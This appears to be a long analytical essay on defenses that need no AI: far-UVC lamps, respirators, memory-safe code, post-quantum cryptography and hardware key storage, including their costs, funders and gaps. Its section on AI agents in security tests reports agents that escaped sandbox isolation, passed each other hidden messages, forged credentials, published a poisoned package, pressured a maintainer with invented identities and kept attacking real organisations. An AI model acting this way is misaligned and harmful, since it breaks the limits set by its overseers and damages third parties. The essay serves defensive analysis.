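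### Old software

The obstacle to memory safety is the amount of C and C++ already in use. The Intel and Bun conversions cost 2 to 31 cents a line. At those rates, translating a billion lines would cost between $20 million and $310 million, which a large foundation could afford.

Checking the code is harder. In the Intel project, a developer took eight hours to get one command exactly right. At that pace, a billion lines would take about 71,000 hours, or about 40 years of one person's work, and most commands would remain unchecked. Funders can pay people to write tests and review the code that controls access, but they can't make volunteers who maintain a library accept half a million lines they have never read, and funding does little for Android phones too old to receive updates. Developers can write new code in a memory-safe language today at almost no extra cost.

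### The 2030 and 2035 dates

Governments have set deadlines for replacing the public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. NIST (2026) published its final transition plan on October 27, 2026, after issuing a draft in November 2024. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods after 2030, which means an organization may keep using them but must accept the risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035.

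The White House's June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* and a budget-office memorandum set earlier dates for the most sensitive US federal systems.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2030 | Federal agencies support TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections |
| December 31, 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems agree on secret keys with post-quantum methods |
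| December 31, 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | The whole federal government finishes the transition |

Key agreement comes first because adversaries may already be recording encrypted traffic. Britain and the European Union also aim to finish most of the work by 2035, according to Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*. Britain wants its most urgent systems done by 2031, and the EU wants high-risk uses done by the end of 2030.

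These dates are ambitious. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, a transition starting with the first three standards in August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 target is near the early end of that range, and the 2030 target allows less than two-thirds of the shortest time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that NIST concedes the deadlines "leave little margin". It also mentions a report from the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, that federal agencies have not prepared adequately.

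The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to tell whether an organization is already late. Let $x$ be the number of years its data must stay secret, $y$ the years it needs to migrate, and $z$ the years until someone has a large quantum computer. Some of its data will be exposed if

$$x + y > z.$$

If a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and finishes migrating at the end of 2030, then $y$ is about 4 and the sum is 24. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) puts mainstream estimates of $z$ at 5 to 20 years, so even at 20 years some of the hospital's records are exposed if someone is recording its traffic. If the records had to stay private for only five years, the hospital would be safe if the computer took more than nine years to arrive. Migrating faster reduces how much future traffic an eavesdropper can read, but no amount of money can recover traffic that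 someone has already copied.

The dates will affect private companies through contracts. US procurement officials must propose a rule by December 19, 2026, requiring covered federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The rule could also lead companies it does not cover to move sooner, such as banks, which buy much of their software from the same vendors as the government. Governments can influence the market this way without a large budget of their own.

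NIST finished its plan five weeks before Anthropic published its quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If researchers improve the attack, some organizations will have to migrate twice. The plan allows hybrids, and the budget office's memorandum requires new applications to use libraries in which developers can swap one method for another. These rules would make a second migration cheaper, but they can't help with equipment that owners can't update.

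### Keys in hardware

Buying an HSM is quicker than making a company's programs use it. Engineers must find every program that now reads a key from a file and change it to request signatures from the device instead.

Post-quantum migration adds to the work, because many of the devices need new firmware and a new certificate. In one reporting period, NIST validated 1,598 implementations of its approved algorithms, with 170 validations for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This validation is an early step in certifying a whole device. A customer who buys an HSM now and keeps it for ten years will still have it after 2035, so a device that can't be upgraded to the post-quantum algorithms is already a bad purchase.

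The new signatures are also larger. Regenscheid (2026), in slides from NIST, gives 384 bytes for an RSA signature of a common size and 2,420 bytes for the smallest ML-DSA signature. The difference hardly matters to a bank's website, but it is a serious problem for satellite navigation and for cars that exchange warnings by radio, because their messages have to be short. Engineers have to redesign those systems, and more money speeds up the work only as far as the makers of satellites, cars and receivers can agree on a common format.

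### Why so few people buy

Many of these defenses protect people who don't pay for them. A restaurant owner who installs germicidal lamps prevents some infections among her guests, their families and their colleagues, but she saves money only on her own staff's sick days. A power company that stocks respirators keeps electricity running for customers who would never know the respirators had helped. DigiNotar's weak security mostly harmed people in Iran who had never heard of the company.

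Suppose a lamp costs $C$ and gives society a benefit $B$, of which the buyer keeps a share $\alpha$. Society gains from the lamp whenever $B > C$, but a buyer who looks only at the accounts will install it only if

$$\alpha > \frac{C}{B}.$$

*Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) modeled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms. In a normal winter, the lamps' benefits were 10 to 110 times their costs in Germany and 30 to 290 times in Switzerland. In a severe pandemic with an eight-week wave, the benefits were 1,000 to 20,500 times the costs across the two countries.

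If those figures are right, an owner would need to keep only between 1/300 and 1/10 of the winter benefit for a lamp to pay for itself. A restaurant might keep less than that. An employer who pays for sick leave plausibly keeps more, so many offices should already be buying lamps out of self-interest. Spillover benefits therefore can't fully explain weak demand.

Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*, the launch post of a new philanthropic fund, gives other reasons, based on interviews with possible customers, health experts and suppliers. People don't think of indoor air as an urgent problem outside a pandemic. A worker may catch a virus in many places, so an employer can't easily tell whether the office lamps helped. Buyers also have no trusted way to compare products.

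The employer's doubts about whether lamps work are reasonable. Matysik and colleagues used a model to calculate avoided infections and say the results need real-world validation. The largest trials of cleaner air in care homes found little or no benefit. If the lamps prevented only a tenth of the infections in the model, the German ratios for a normal winter would fall to between 1 and 11. In the worst case, the benefits to society would barely cover the cost of the lamps, and the owner's share of those benefits would not. This uncertainty alone makes a large trial worth funding, but no single owner will pay for it because the result would help every building owner.

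Even if a trial had favorable results, the restaurant owner would have little reason to act. Intercept expects truly widespread use only if rules require clean air in crowded places. It notes that only about 40% of American commercial buildings have fire sprinklers, even though sprinklers protect the owner's building as well as everyone inside.

### The money of 2025 and 2026

Intercept started in June 2026 with money from the payments company Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Bill Gates and others. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also supports it and runs its own biosecurity fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a separate programme, which Zaremba describes in *Resilience in the age of AI*. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, announces its awards in *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*. The British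 government is founding an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits and access instead of cash, according to Stan (2026) in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | $500 million | Preventive medicines against many respiratory viruses, and air cleaning |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience programme | Over $130 million, in grants it was still finalizing | Biological and cyber defense, AI model safety, effects of AI on young people |
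| ARPA-H, BREATHE programme | Up to $156 million over five years | Air sensors, and software that adjusts ventilation or disinfection |
| UK government, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in credits, access and support from companies | AI for early detection, vaccines and treatments |
| Blueprint Biosecurity, EXHALE programme | About $1 million | Far-UVC tests on exhaled droplets |

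Only part of this money goes to defenses that work without AI. Intercept does not say in its post how it will divide its money between medicines and clean air. ARPA-H pays four teams mainly to build sensors, which they will test in emergency departments, military medical centers, daycare centers and 60 schools. Several of the sensors detect particular microbes, so a new pathogen might not trigger the ventilation. The programme is also small, at about $31 million a year, compared with the more than $180 billion a year in US healthcare costs that ARPA-H attributes to poor indoor air.

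Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the resilience programme, wants to give priority to pathogen-agnostic measures such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which is close to the case for AI-free defenses. For cyber defense, he wants to help organizations with little money, and he mentions AI that finds and repairs flaws. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed his essay as the programme's latest news, so outsiders could not yet see how much had gone to masks. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for public health and biology data, which the foundation announced in September. Some of those datasets will help test whether models can predict how drugs behave in the body. These grants are the kind most likely to improve biological AI, and they are about as large as the resilience programme's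 first round.

Intercept's targets show how far even $500 million might go. It wants air cleaning that removes at least 75% of infectious particles and has a path to at least half of the indoor spaces where people infect each other. If all transmission happened in such spaces and people mixed evenly, that would cut it by 37.5%, or a factor of 1.6. Buterin's estimate assumed a factor of 4. Intercept also wants medicines that prevent 75% of symptomatic infections and reach about 60% of people. If they cut transmission as much as symptoms, the two together would leave

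$$(1 - 0.5 \times 0.75)(1 - 0.6 \times 0.75) \approx 0.34$$

of the original transmission. That is just enough to stop a virus with an $R_0$ of 2.9, near the top of the range of 1 to 3 that Intercept gives for most seasonal viruses. Against an engineered virus that the medicines did not cover, only the factor of 1.6 would remain, and the first strain of Covid would have kept spreading.

The medicines will also come later. Intercept hopes for mid-stage trial results from existing candidates in three to four years and expects the better ones to take longer than five to seven years to reach the market.

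### Is money the constraint?

Skeptics can point to Canada, which bought far more N95s than it could use and is now writing them off. Federal agencies have legal deadlines for post-quantum migration and still aren't ready. In both cases, the spending achieved much less than it should have because nobody managed the result.

Intercept has evidence on the other side. Before a symposium of about 40 scientists, drug-company research leaders, investors and regulatory experts, it asked attendees what the main reason would be if nobody had managed to prevent most respiratory infections in ten years. Lack of funding came first and technical difficulty second. Many respondents would benefit from more funding, and because the symposium was about medicines, the survey is weak evidence about lamps or masks.

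How much money would help differs by defense. Respirators mostly need money, as long as some of it pays for storage, fit testing and replacement. More money for far-UVC would fund a trial large enough to detect a modest effect, which could finish several winters sooner than a series of small trials. Current funding is small enough that an extra $20 million would probably change what researchers can learn by 2030. Post-quantum migration depends more on vendors, certification laboratories and staff who know where the old cryptography is used. A grant could pay for inventories at hospitals and water companies, which have no federal deadline and few specialists, but a large bank needs a deadline more than it needs money. For old software, money can pay for tests and reviewers, but there may be few people who know a thirty-year-old program well.

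A large budget can also come too late. In 2009 and 2020, governments tried to buy masks during a pandemic, when everyone else wanted them too. The same $2.5 billion would buy far more protection in a year without a pandemic, but few politicians want to spend it then.

### Gifts from AI companies

Some of this money comes from companies whose products add to the danger. Zaremba acknowledges that AI tools for biology could make it easier to create harmful pathogens. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI and Anthropic profit from selling the models while charity pays to address only a small part of the risk, and that the donors choose which risks get attention. Fortune (2026) reports the foundation's plans alongside lawsuits over chatbots and mental health, worries about electricity bills near data centers, and doubts about AI in war. A donation may also win goodwill that helps a company resist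 regulation.

The reply is that those who create a risk ought to help pay for protection against it, and that a filter works equally well no matter who bought it. This is a good argument for accepting the money, since refusing it would leave fewer people protected without slowing any AI training. It doesn't show that the gifts are large enough, or that they should replace rules on what companies may release. Buterin's proposal for legal liability would make such payments mandatory and tie their size to the harm.

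It also matters whether donors give cash or credits. Intercept can spend cash on air filters that have nothing to do with the donor. The British lab gets model credits from the partners listed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, with OpenAI giving £100 million in computing, credits and access to its strongest relevant models. Credits cost a company less than their listed price, and a government's scientists come to rely on the company's products by using them. The work could still be valuable, particularly for designing vaccines, but it is spending on AI-driven defense, and the lab would have to start buying access if the companies withdrew.

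The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year and $25 billion on resilience and medicine in the longer term. A tenth of the $25 billion would buy a reusable respirator for every critical-infrastructure worker in the United States. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a slump in AI could shrink its grants. This makes it better suited to one-time costs, such as a trial or the first purchase of masks, than to replacing expired filters every five years, which needs regular public funding.

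## What these defenses cannot cover

A government that bought all five defenses, installed them in time and paid for their upkeep would still leave many dangers uncovered. In the table, "strong" means a defense blocks most of the threat where people use it properly, and "some" means it gives partial protection or limits the damage. A blank means it does nothing useful.

| Threat | Far-UVC | Respirators | Memory-safe code | Cryptography | Hardware for keys |
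|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne disease in a room with lamps | Some | Strong | | | |
| Airborne disease at home or outdoors | | Some | | | |
| Disease spread by touch | Some | | | | |
| Disease spread by food, water or insects | | | | | |
| Attacks on crops and livestock | | | | | |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Some | Some | | | |
| Break-in through a memory error | | | Strong | Some | Some |
| Break-in through another software flaw | | | | Some | Some |
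| Stolen or guessed login | | | | Some | Some |
| Misconfigured system | | | | Some | Some |
| Poisoned software package | | | | Some | Some |
| Deceived insider | | | | Some | Some |
| Mass persuasion | | | | | |
| Power in the hands of whoever controls AI | | | | Some | |
| AI that people have put in charge | | | | | Some |

Far-UVC is rated only "some," even in a room with lamps, because no randomized trial has yet shown that people under the lamps catch fewer infections. More than half of the blanks are there because lamps and masks don't stop network intrusions, and code and keys don't stop germs.

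### Disease that lamps and masks miss

Lamps protect only the rooms that have them. This matters little on an open street, because outdoor air dilutes what people breathe out. Homes are a bigger gap. Families share air for half the day, and nobody can wear a respirator while eating or asleep.

Respirators and far-UVC do less than gloves and soap against diseases that spread by touch. A respirator leaves the wearer's hands bare. Far-UVC inactivates microbes on surfaces, but only where the light lands, so the underside of a bed rail stays contaminated.

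The row for food, water and insects is empty because germs that spread these ways do not pass through the air that a lamp or mask cleans. Cities already protect against these diseases without AI, through measures such as chlorine and filters for water, pasteurization for milk, and nets and drainage against mosquitoes. A funder who cares about these diseases can support those measures, which have a far longer track record than far-UVC.

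Water treatment works only while the plant keeps running, which links this row to cyber defense. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports a survey that asked industrial security chiefs what would happen if intruders took over all their office systems. Of those who answered, 38% expected their plants to run indefinitely while cut off from other networks, and 62% expected to get by for a while on manual controls. None expected a shutdown, though their engineers were less sure. Manual control is a defense that doesn't depend on AI, but the plant must still employ people who know how to use it.

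Respirators and germicidal lamps do little to protect crops and livestock, and an attack on either can do great damage without making anyone ill. When foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people, reached Britain in 2001, the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals and the epidemic cost around £8 billion. Governments can inspect farms, stop the movement of animals, store vaccine and encourage farmers to grow varied crops. They can also keep food reserves, which feed people whichever disease has struck.

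Mirror-image bacteria are a harder case. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life mostly uses one form of each. Nobody has built a bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune defenses might fail against one, because many work by recognizing the shape of a microbe's molecules, and that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They said that nobody should make one, and judged that the ability to do so was probably at least ten years away.

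A mirror-image bacterium would have the same size and weight as its ordinary counterpart, so a respirator should catch it just as well. Its molecules would also absorb the light of an ordinary lamp as much as ordinary molecules do, so far-UVC ought to work too. But scientists who have assessed the risk expected many natural predators of bacteria to be unable to attack it, which could let it spread through the environment. People might then meet it in soil, wounds and food for years, longer than anyone can wear a respirator. The sensible defense is not to build it, and a ban should be easier to agree on than a ban on advanced AI because very few people would have to give anything up.

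### Getting in without breaking the lock

Intruders rarely need to defeat the strongest part of a computer system. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from before models as strong as Mythos Preview existed. Of the breaches where investigators knew how an outsider first got in, 31% began with a software flaw, 16% with a phishing message, and 13% with a stolen or guessed login.

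These shares set an upper limit on what two of the defenses could have done. If 70% of the exploited flaws were memory errors, the highest share that Arvinte and Cornelius give for severe flaws, memory-safe code would have closed about 22% of the entry points. Physical login keys could have closed at most the 29% that began with phishing or a login, and probably fewer, since some phishing messages carry a harmful program and never ask for a password. If every organization had used both defenses, they would have covered at most about half of the entry points.

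Memory safety matters less for companies that keep their data on rented cloud computers. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, in the 2025 cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. But SecurityWeek reports that they accounted for only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases. Voice phishing, in which a caller poses as a colleague or a help-desk worker, led with 23%, followed by break-ins through another company at 17% and stolen credentials at 16%. Two criminal groups were responsible for much of the voice phishing, and one group's habits can change such figures considerably. The cloud provider also maintains much of the software, which probably explains part of the lower share of exploits.

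A valid login also helps an intruder who is already inside the network. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that stolen or misused credentials played some part in 39% of the breaches, three times the share that began with them. An intruder with a valid login looks like an employee to the network, so access controls let them through.

Misconfiguration means that software works as its makers intended but its owner has set it up badly, for instance by leaving an administrator's page open to the internet. A compiler cannot detect this kind of mistake. Encryption can help if the owner has left a storage folder open but kept the key elsewhere. The repairs are simple but slow. Verizon found that clearing half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions at outside suppliers took almost eight months. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every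 4.2 months, it grows nearly fourfold in that time.

Most programs also include packages, ready-made code that strangers publish. A digital signature on a package shows which account published it and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the account's owner is honest or still controls the account. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that someone had used stolen logins for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to put a password-stealing program into tens of thousands of projects. The program ran in more than 1,800 of them. Governments do this too. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the compromise of several popular packages to a group tied to North Korea.

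### AI agents that attacked during tests

Between April and July 2026, AI agents in security tests attacked real organizations and people on their own initiative. The incidents show which barriers held and which failed, but not how often a public product would behave this way, because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to solve hacking puzzles without internet access or help from one another. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents got around their isolation through flaws in a shared internal service, left each other messages there, and searched for answers outside. Their main target was Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found 14 publicly exposed logins that still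 worked. Others used previously unknown flaws in the site's software to take over servers and collect more credentials.

Memory-safe code would not have prevented the two Hugging Face flaws that OpenAI lists, because both were mistakes in what the software allowed. Better key storage might have helped at OpenAI, where the agents obtained a key that the internal service used to sign logins and forged an administrator's credentials. If the key had been kept in a hardware security module, the agents could not have copied it, though they might still have sent the module signing requests.

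People missed warnings too. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the service, and within days the agents were online again.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the central claim that the agents coordinated a hack lasting several days. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's computing clusters on July 19, for which outsiders depend mostly on the company's account.

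The incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, without needing sophisticated flaws. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

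In one of those cases, Mythos 5 published a poisoned package in a public software library. The library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to inspect them, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, most of them part of a sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human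 vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Criminals use AI to exploit the same gaps. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or small group with modest skills who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in early 2026. The devices had control pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login check. In another case, a criminal's AI agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. A person still wrote the instructions, and Google said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets.

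Since then, agents have begun to fund their own attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports a campaign in October and November in which agents stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Amazon caught the agents with decoys, which Moses, the security chief who wrote Amazon's account, describes as a worldwide network of sensors. A decoy has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to use it is suspect, and no AI is needed to judge the visitor. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had succeeded at two other companies.

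In each of the cases below, defenders could have strengthened the missing barrier without AI.

| Case | Barrier that was missing or misused | Measure that needs no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Isolation that depended on shared software, logins left in public view, a key that software could read | A physically separate test network, logins that expire quickly, an HSM for the signing key |
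| Anthropic's three organizations | Strong passwords, a login on every service, a closed test network | Physical login keys, systems that are closed by default, a waiting period before installing new packages |
| The software project in AISI's test | Approval that rested on one person | A second reviewer who does not talk to the contributor |
| The 600 devices | Closed control pages and a second login check | Control pages that only the internal network can reach, physical login keys |

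Most of these measures have long been recommended, yet many real systems still lack them. This is a reason to fund people to install them, and also to doubt that any new defense will be adopted everywhere.

### People who can be talked round

Digital signatures can prove who sent a message, and a physical login key will not sign a login for a fake website. Neither helps when a person is on the real website but has been persuaded to do something harmful there.

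Attackers already do well by talking to people. In the phishing simulations that Verizon studied, people fell for fake calls and text messages at a median rate 40% higher than for fake emails, though only 35 of the campaigns used calls or texts. The agent in AISI's test also tried to talk its way in, and failed. But unlike a human caller, a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and use in each what worked in the others.

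At that scale, persuasion can defeat a defense by turning people against it. An attacker could convince office workers that far-UVC lamps cause cancer, or voters that a respirator stockpile is a waste of money. Canada threw out millions of masks to save on storage, even though no one was trying to persuade it to. Every cell in this row is empty because all five defenses need someone to buy them and keep them in use.

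A persuasive forgery can also pass a check by a person or a camera. One campaign that Cybernews describes used fake live video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Exchanges could instead ask for a signature from a registered device, but a new customer has no device on record.

### Power that arrives with a valid key

These defenses are all designed to stop an outside attacker from getting in. A company or government that controls the strongest AI may not need to break in. It can hold legal authority over the stockpile, own the data centers and write the rules on who may use encryption.

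Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak a plan or work slowly. If AI does the work of soldiers and clerks, a small group can govern with far fewer people who can refuse. Defenses such as clean air and secure software would not weaken its control.

Cryptography gets "some" in this row because it lets opponents talk in private, at least on devices that the group does not control, and because it can split authority. For example, engineers can design a system so that an order takes effect only if three of five officials sign it with separate keys. But the rule binds a leader only while the machines that enforce it remain in use, and a leader who owns the machines can replace them. Protection here has to come mainly from elections, courts and a free press.

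People may also give an AI system authority because it does the job well. For example, a hospital might make an agent the administrator of its network. The network's access controls would then let the agent in everywhere, because the hospital had authorized it. If the agent has bad judgment, or if someone has tampered with its instructions, defenses against break-ins would not stop it from causing harm.

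The attacks during security tests show how much then depends on the model's beliefs. Anthropic compared how three of its models responded to signs that they were attacking real companies. Opus 4.7 recognized this and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. The newest model stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases do not establish a trend. OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers to their puzzles, because they wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had found the answers.

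The cap on signatures would slow such an agent just as it slows an intruder who has reached an HSM. So would a spending limit at the bank, or a rule that a second person must approve any change to the backups. These limits need no AI, but the agent's owner can remove all of them for convenience. Zaremba lists the safety of AI models as a separate field from biological and cyber defense, and says that it will need independent institutions to test the models. Spending on masks or compilers would not replace that work.

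### Which limits bind a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find some route that nobody has defended. To judge how much of each defense would survive such an attacker, it helps to separate the limits that hold at any level of intelligence from the things people have to keep doing.

| Defense | Limit that binds any attacker | What rests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC | Every virus contains protein, which absorbs the light | Owners leave the lamps on and replace them when they wear out |
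| Respirators | A particle that touches a fiber sticks to it | Workers wear them, and somebody replaces expired filters |
| Memory-safe code | A program without unsafe code cannot reach memory outside its bounds, if the compiler is correct | Developers choose the language and check the unsafe parts |
| Cryptography | Guessing a 256-bit key takes more energy than the Sun will ever emit | Users protect their devices and refuse false requests |
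| Hardware for keys | Copying the key requires a flaw in the device or physical access to it | Operators decide which programs may use the key |

The limits on lamps and filters are physical, and laboratories can measure them. The limit on cryptography applies only to guessing, so an AI far better at mathematics than any person might find a shortcut. It might also find a mistake in the compiler. A superintelligence would therefore have some chance of breaking the core of three of these defenses, but it could not defeat the core of lamps or filters by persuasion or reasoning.

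An AI agent would probably not attack the core of any of these defenses, because the targets in the last column are easier. The maintainer in AISI's test refused, which is encouraging, but an attacker needs only one person to agree. If one maintainer in 200 gave in, an agent that approached 1,000 of them would succeed about five times, and compromising one widely used project could be enough. Requiring two approvals helps less than it seems, because the same trick can fool both approvers. If each has a 10% chance of being fooled, the chance that both are fooled is 1% only if the two chances are independent. The thieves who robbed Bybit fooled several approvers with the same false display.

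Some defenses give people fewer chances to make the wrong decision. A worker decides many times a day whether to keep a respirator on, but someone decides only once a year whether to replace a filter in the building's ventilation. A developer must choose to install each repair to a C program, while a Rust program keeps its bounds checks unless somebody rewrites it. If attackers are going to be very persuasive, defenses that depend on fewer decisions are the better choice, even where the others perform better in tests.

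This does not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. An AI that could out-argue anyone, and had years to do it, could persuade people to take down the lamps and stop replacing the filters, so the defenses would at best delay it. They are much more useful against an attacker who is very good at hacking or biology but has to win people over one at a time and risks discovery with each attempt. Every attacker so far fits that description, including the agents in the security tests.

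### What partial cover is worth

The attacker who got into the 600 devices moved on when he met a well-protected network. His notes, which Amazon's investigators read, record repeated failures against systems whose owners had patched them and closed unused ports. AI had let him attack more networks without making him much more skilled. Verizon found a similar pattern among criminals generally. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it observed used techniques with at most one earlier example, so most of it repeated attacks that defenders already know how to stop. However, the data end in November 2025, and newer models can invent more techniques.

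Attackers blocked by one organization can move on to another. If one hospital installs login keys, total harm may hardly change until most hospitals have them. This is a reason to pay for basic protection at the organizations that can least afford it, where Zaremba wants much of the OpenAI Foundation's cyber money to go.

Removing the easy attacks also lets defenders concentrate on the harder ones. Organizations have been falling behind on repairs. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Suppose a team, with or without AI, can investigate 200 alarms a day but receives 1,000, so it misses four out of five. If login keys and closed control pages prevent 700 of them, the same team can investigate two-thirds of the rest, and those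 are more likely to come from skilled intruders. These numbers are invented, but real teams do have a limit on how many alarms they can investigate, since even AI defenders cost money for each alarm they examine.

In a pandemic, the corresponding gain is time. If each patient with an airborne disease infected three others and each round of infection took five days, an outbreak would grow from 100 cases to 100,000 in about 31 days. If lamps and respirators only halved transmission, each patient would still infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing, but it would take about 85 days to reach the same size. In the extra 54 days, factories could make more respirators and governments could deliver them. That might also be enough time to finish testing a treatment already in development.
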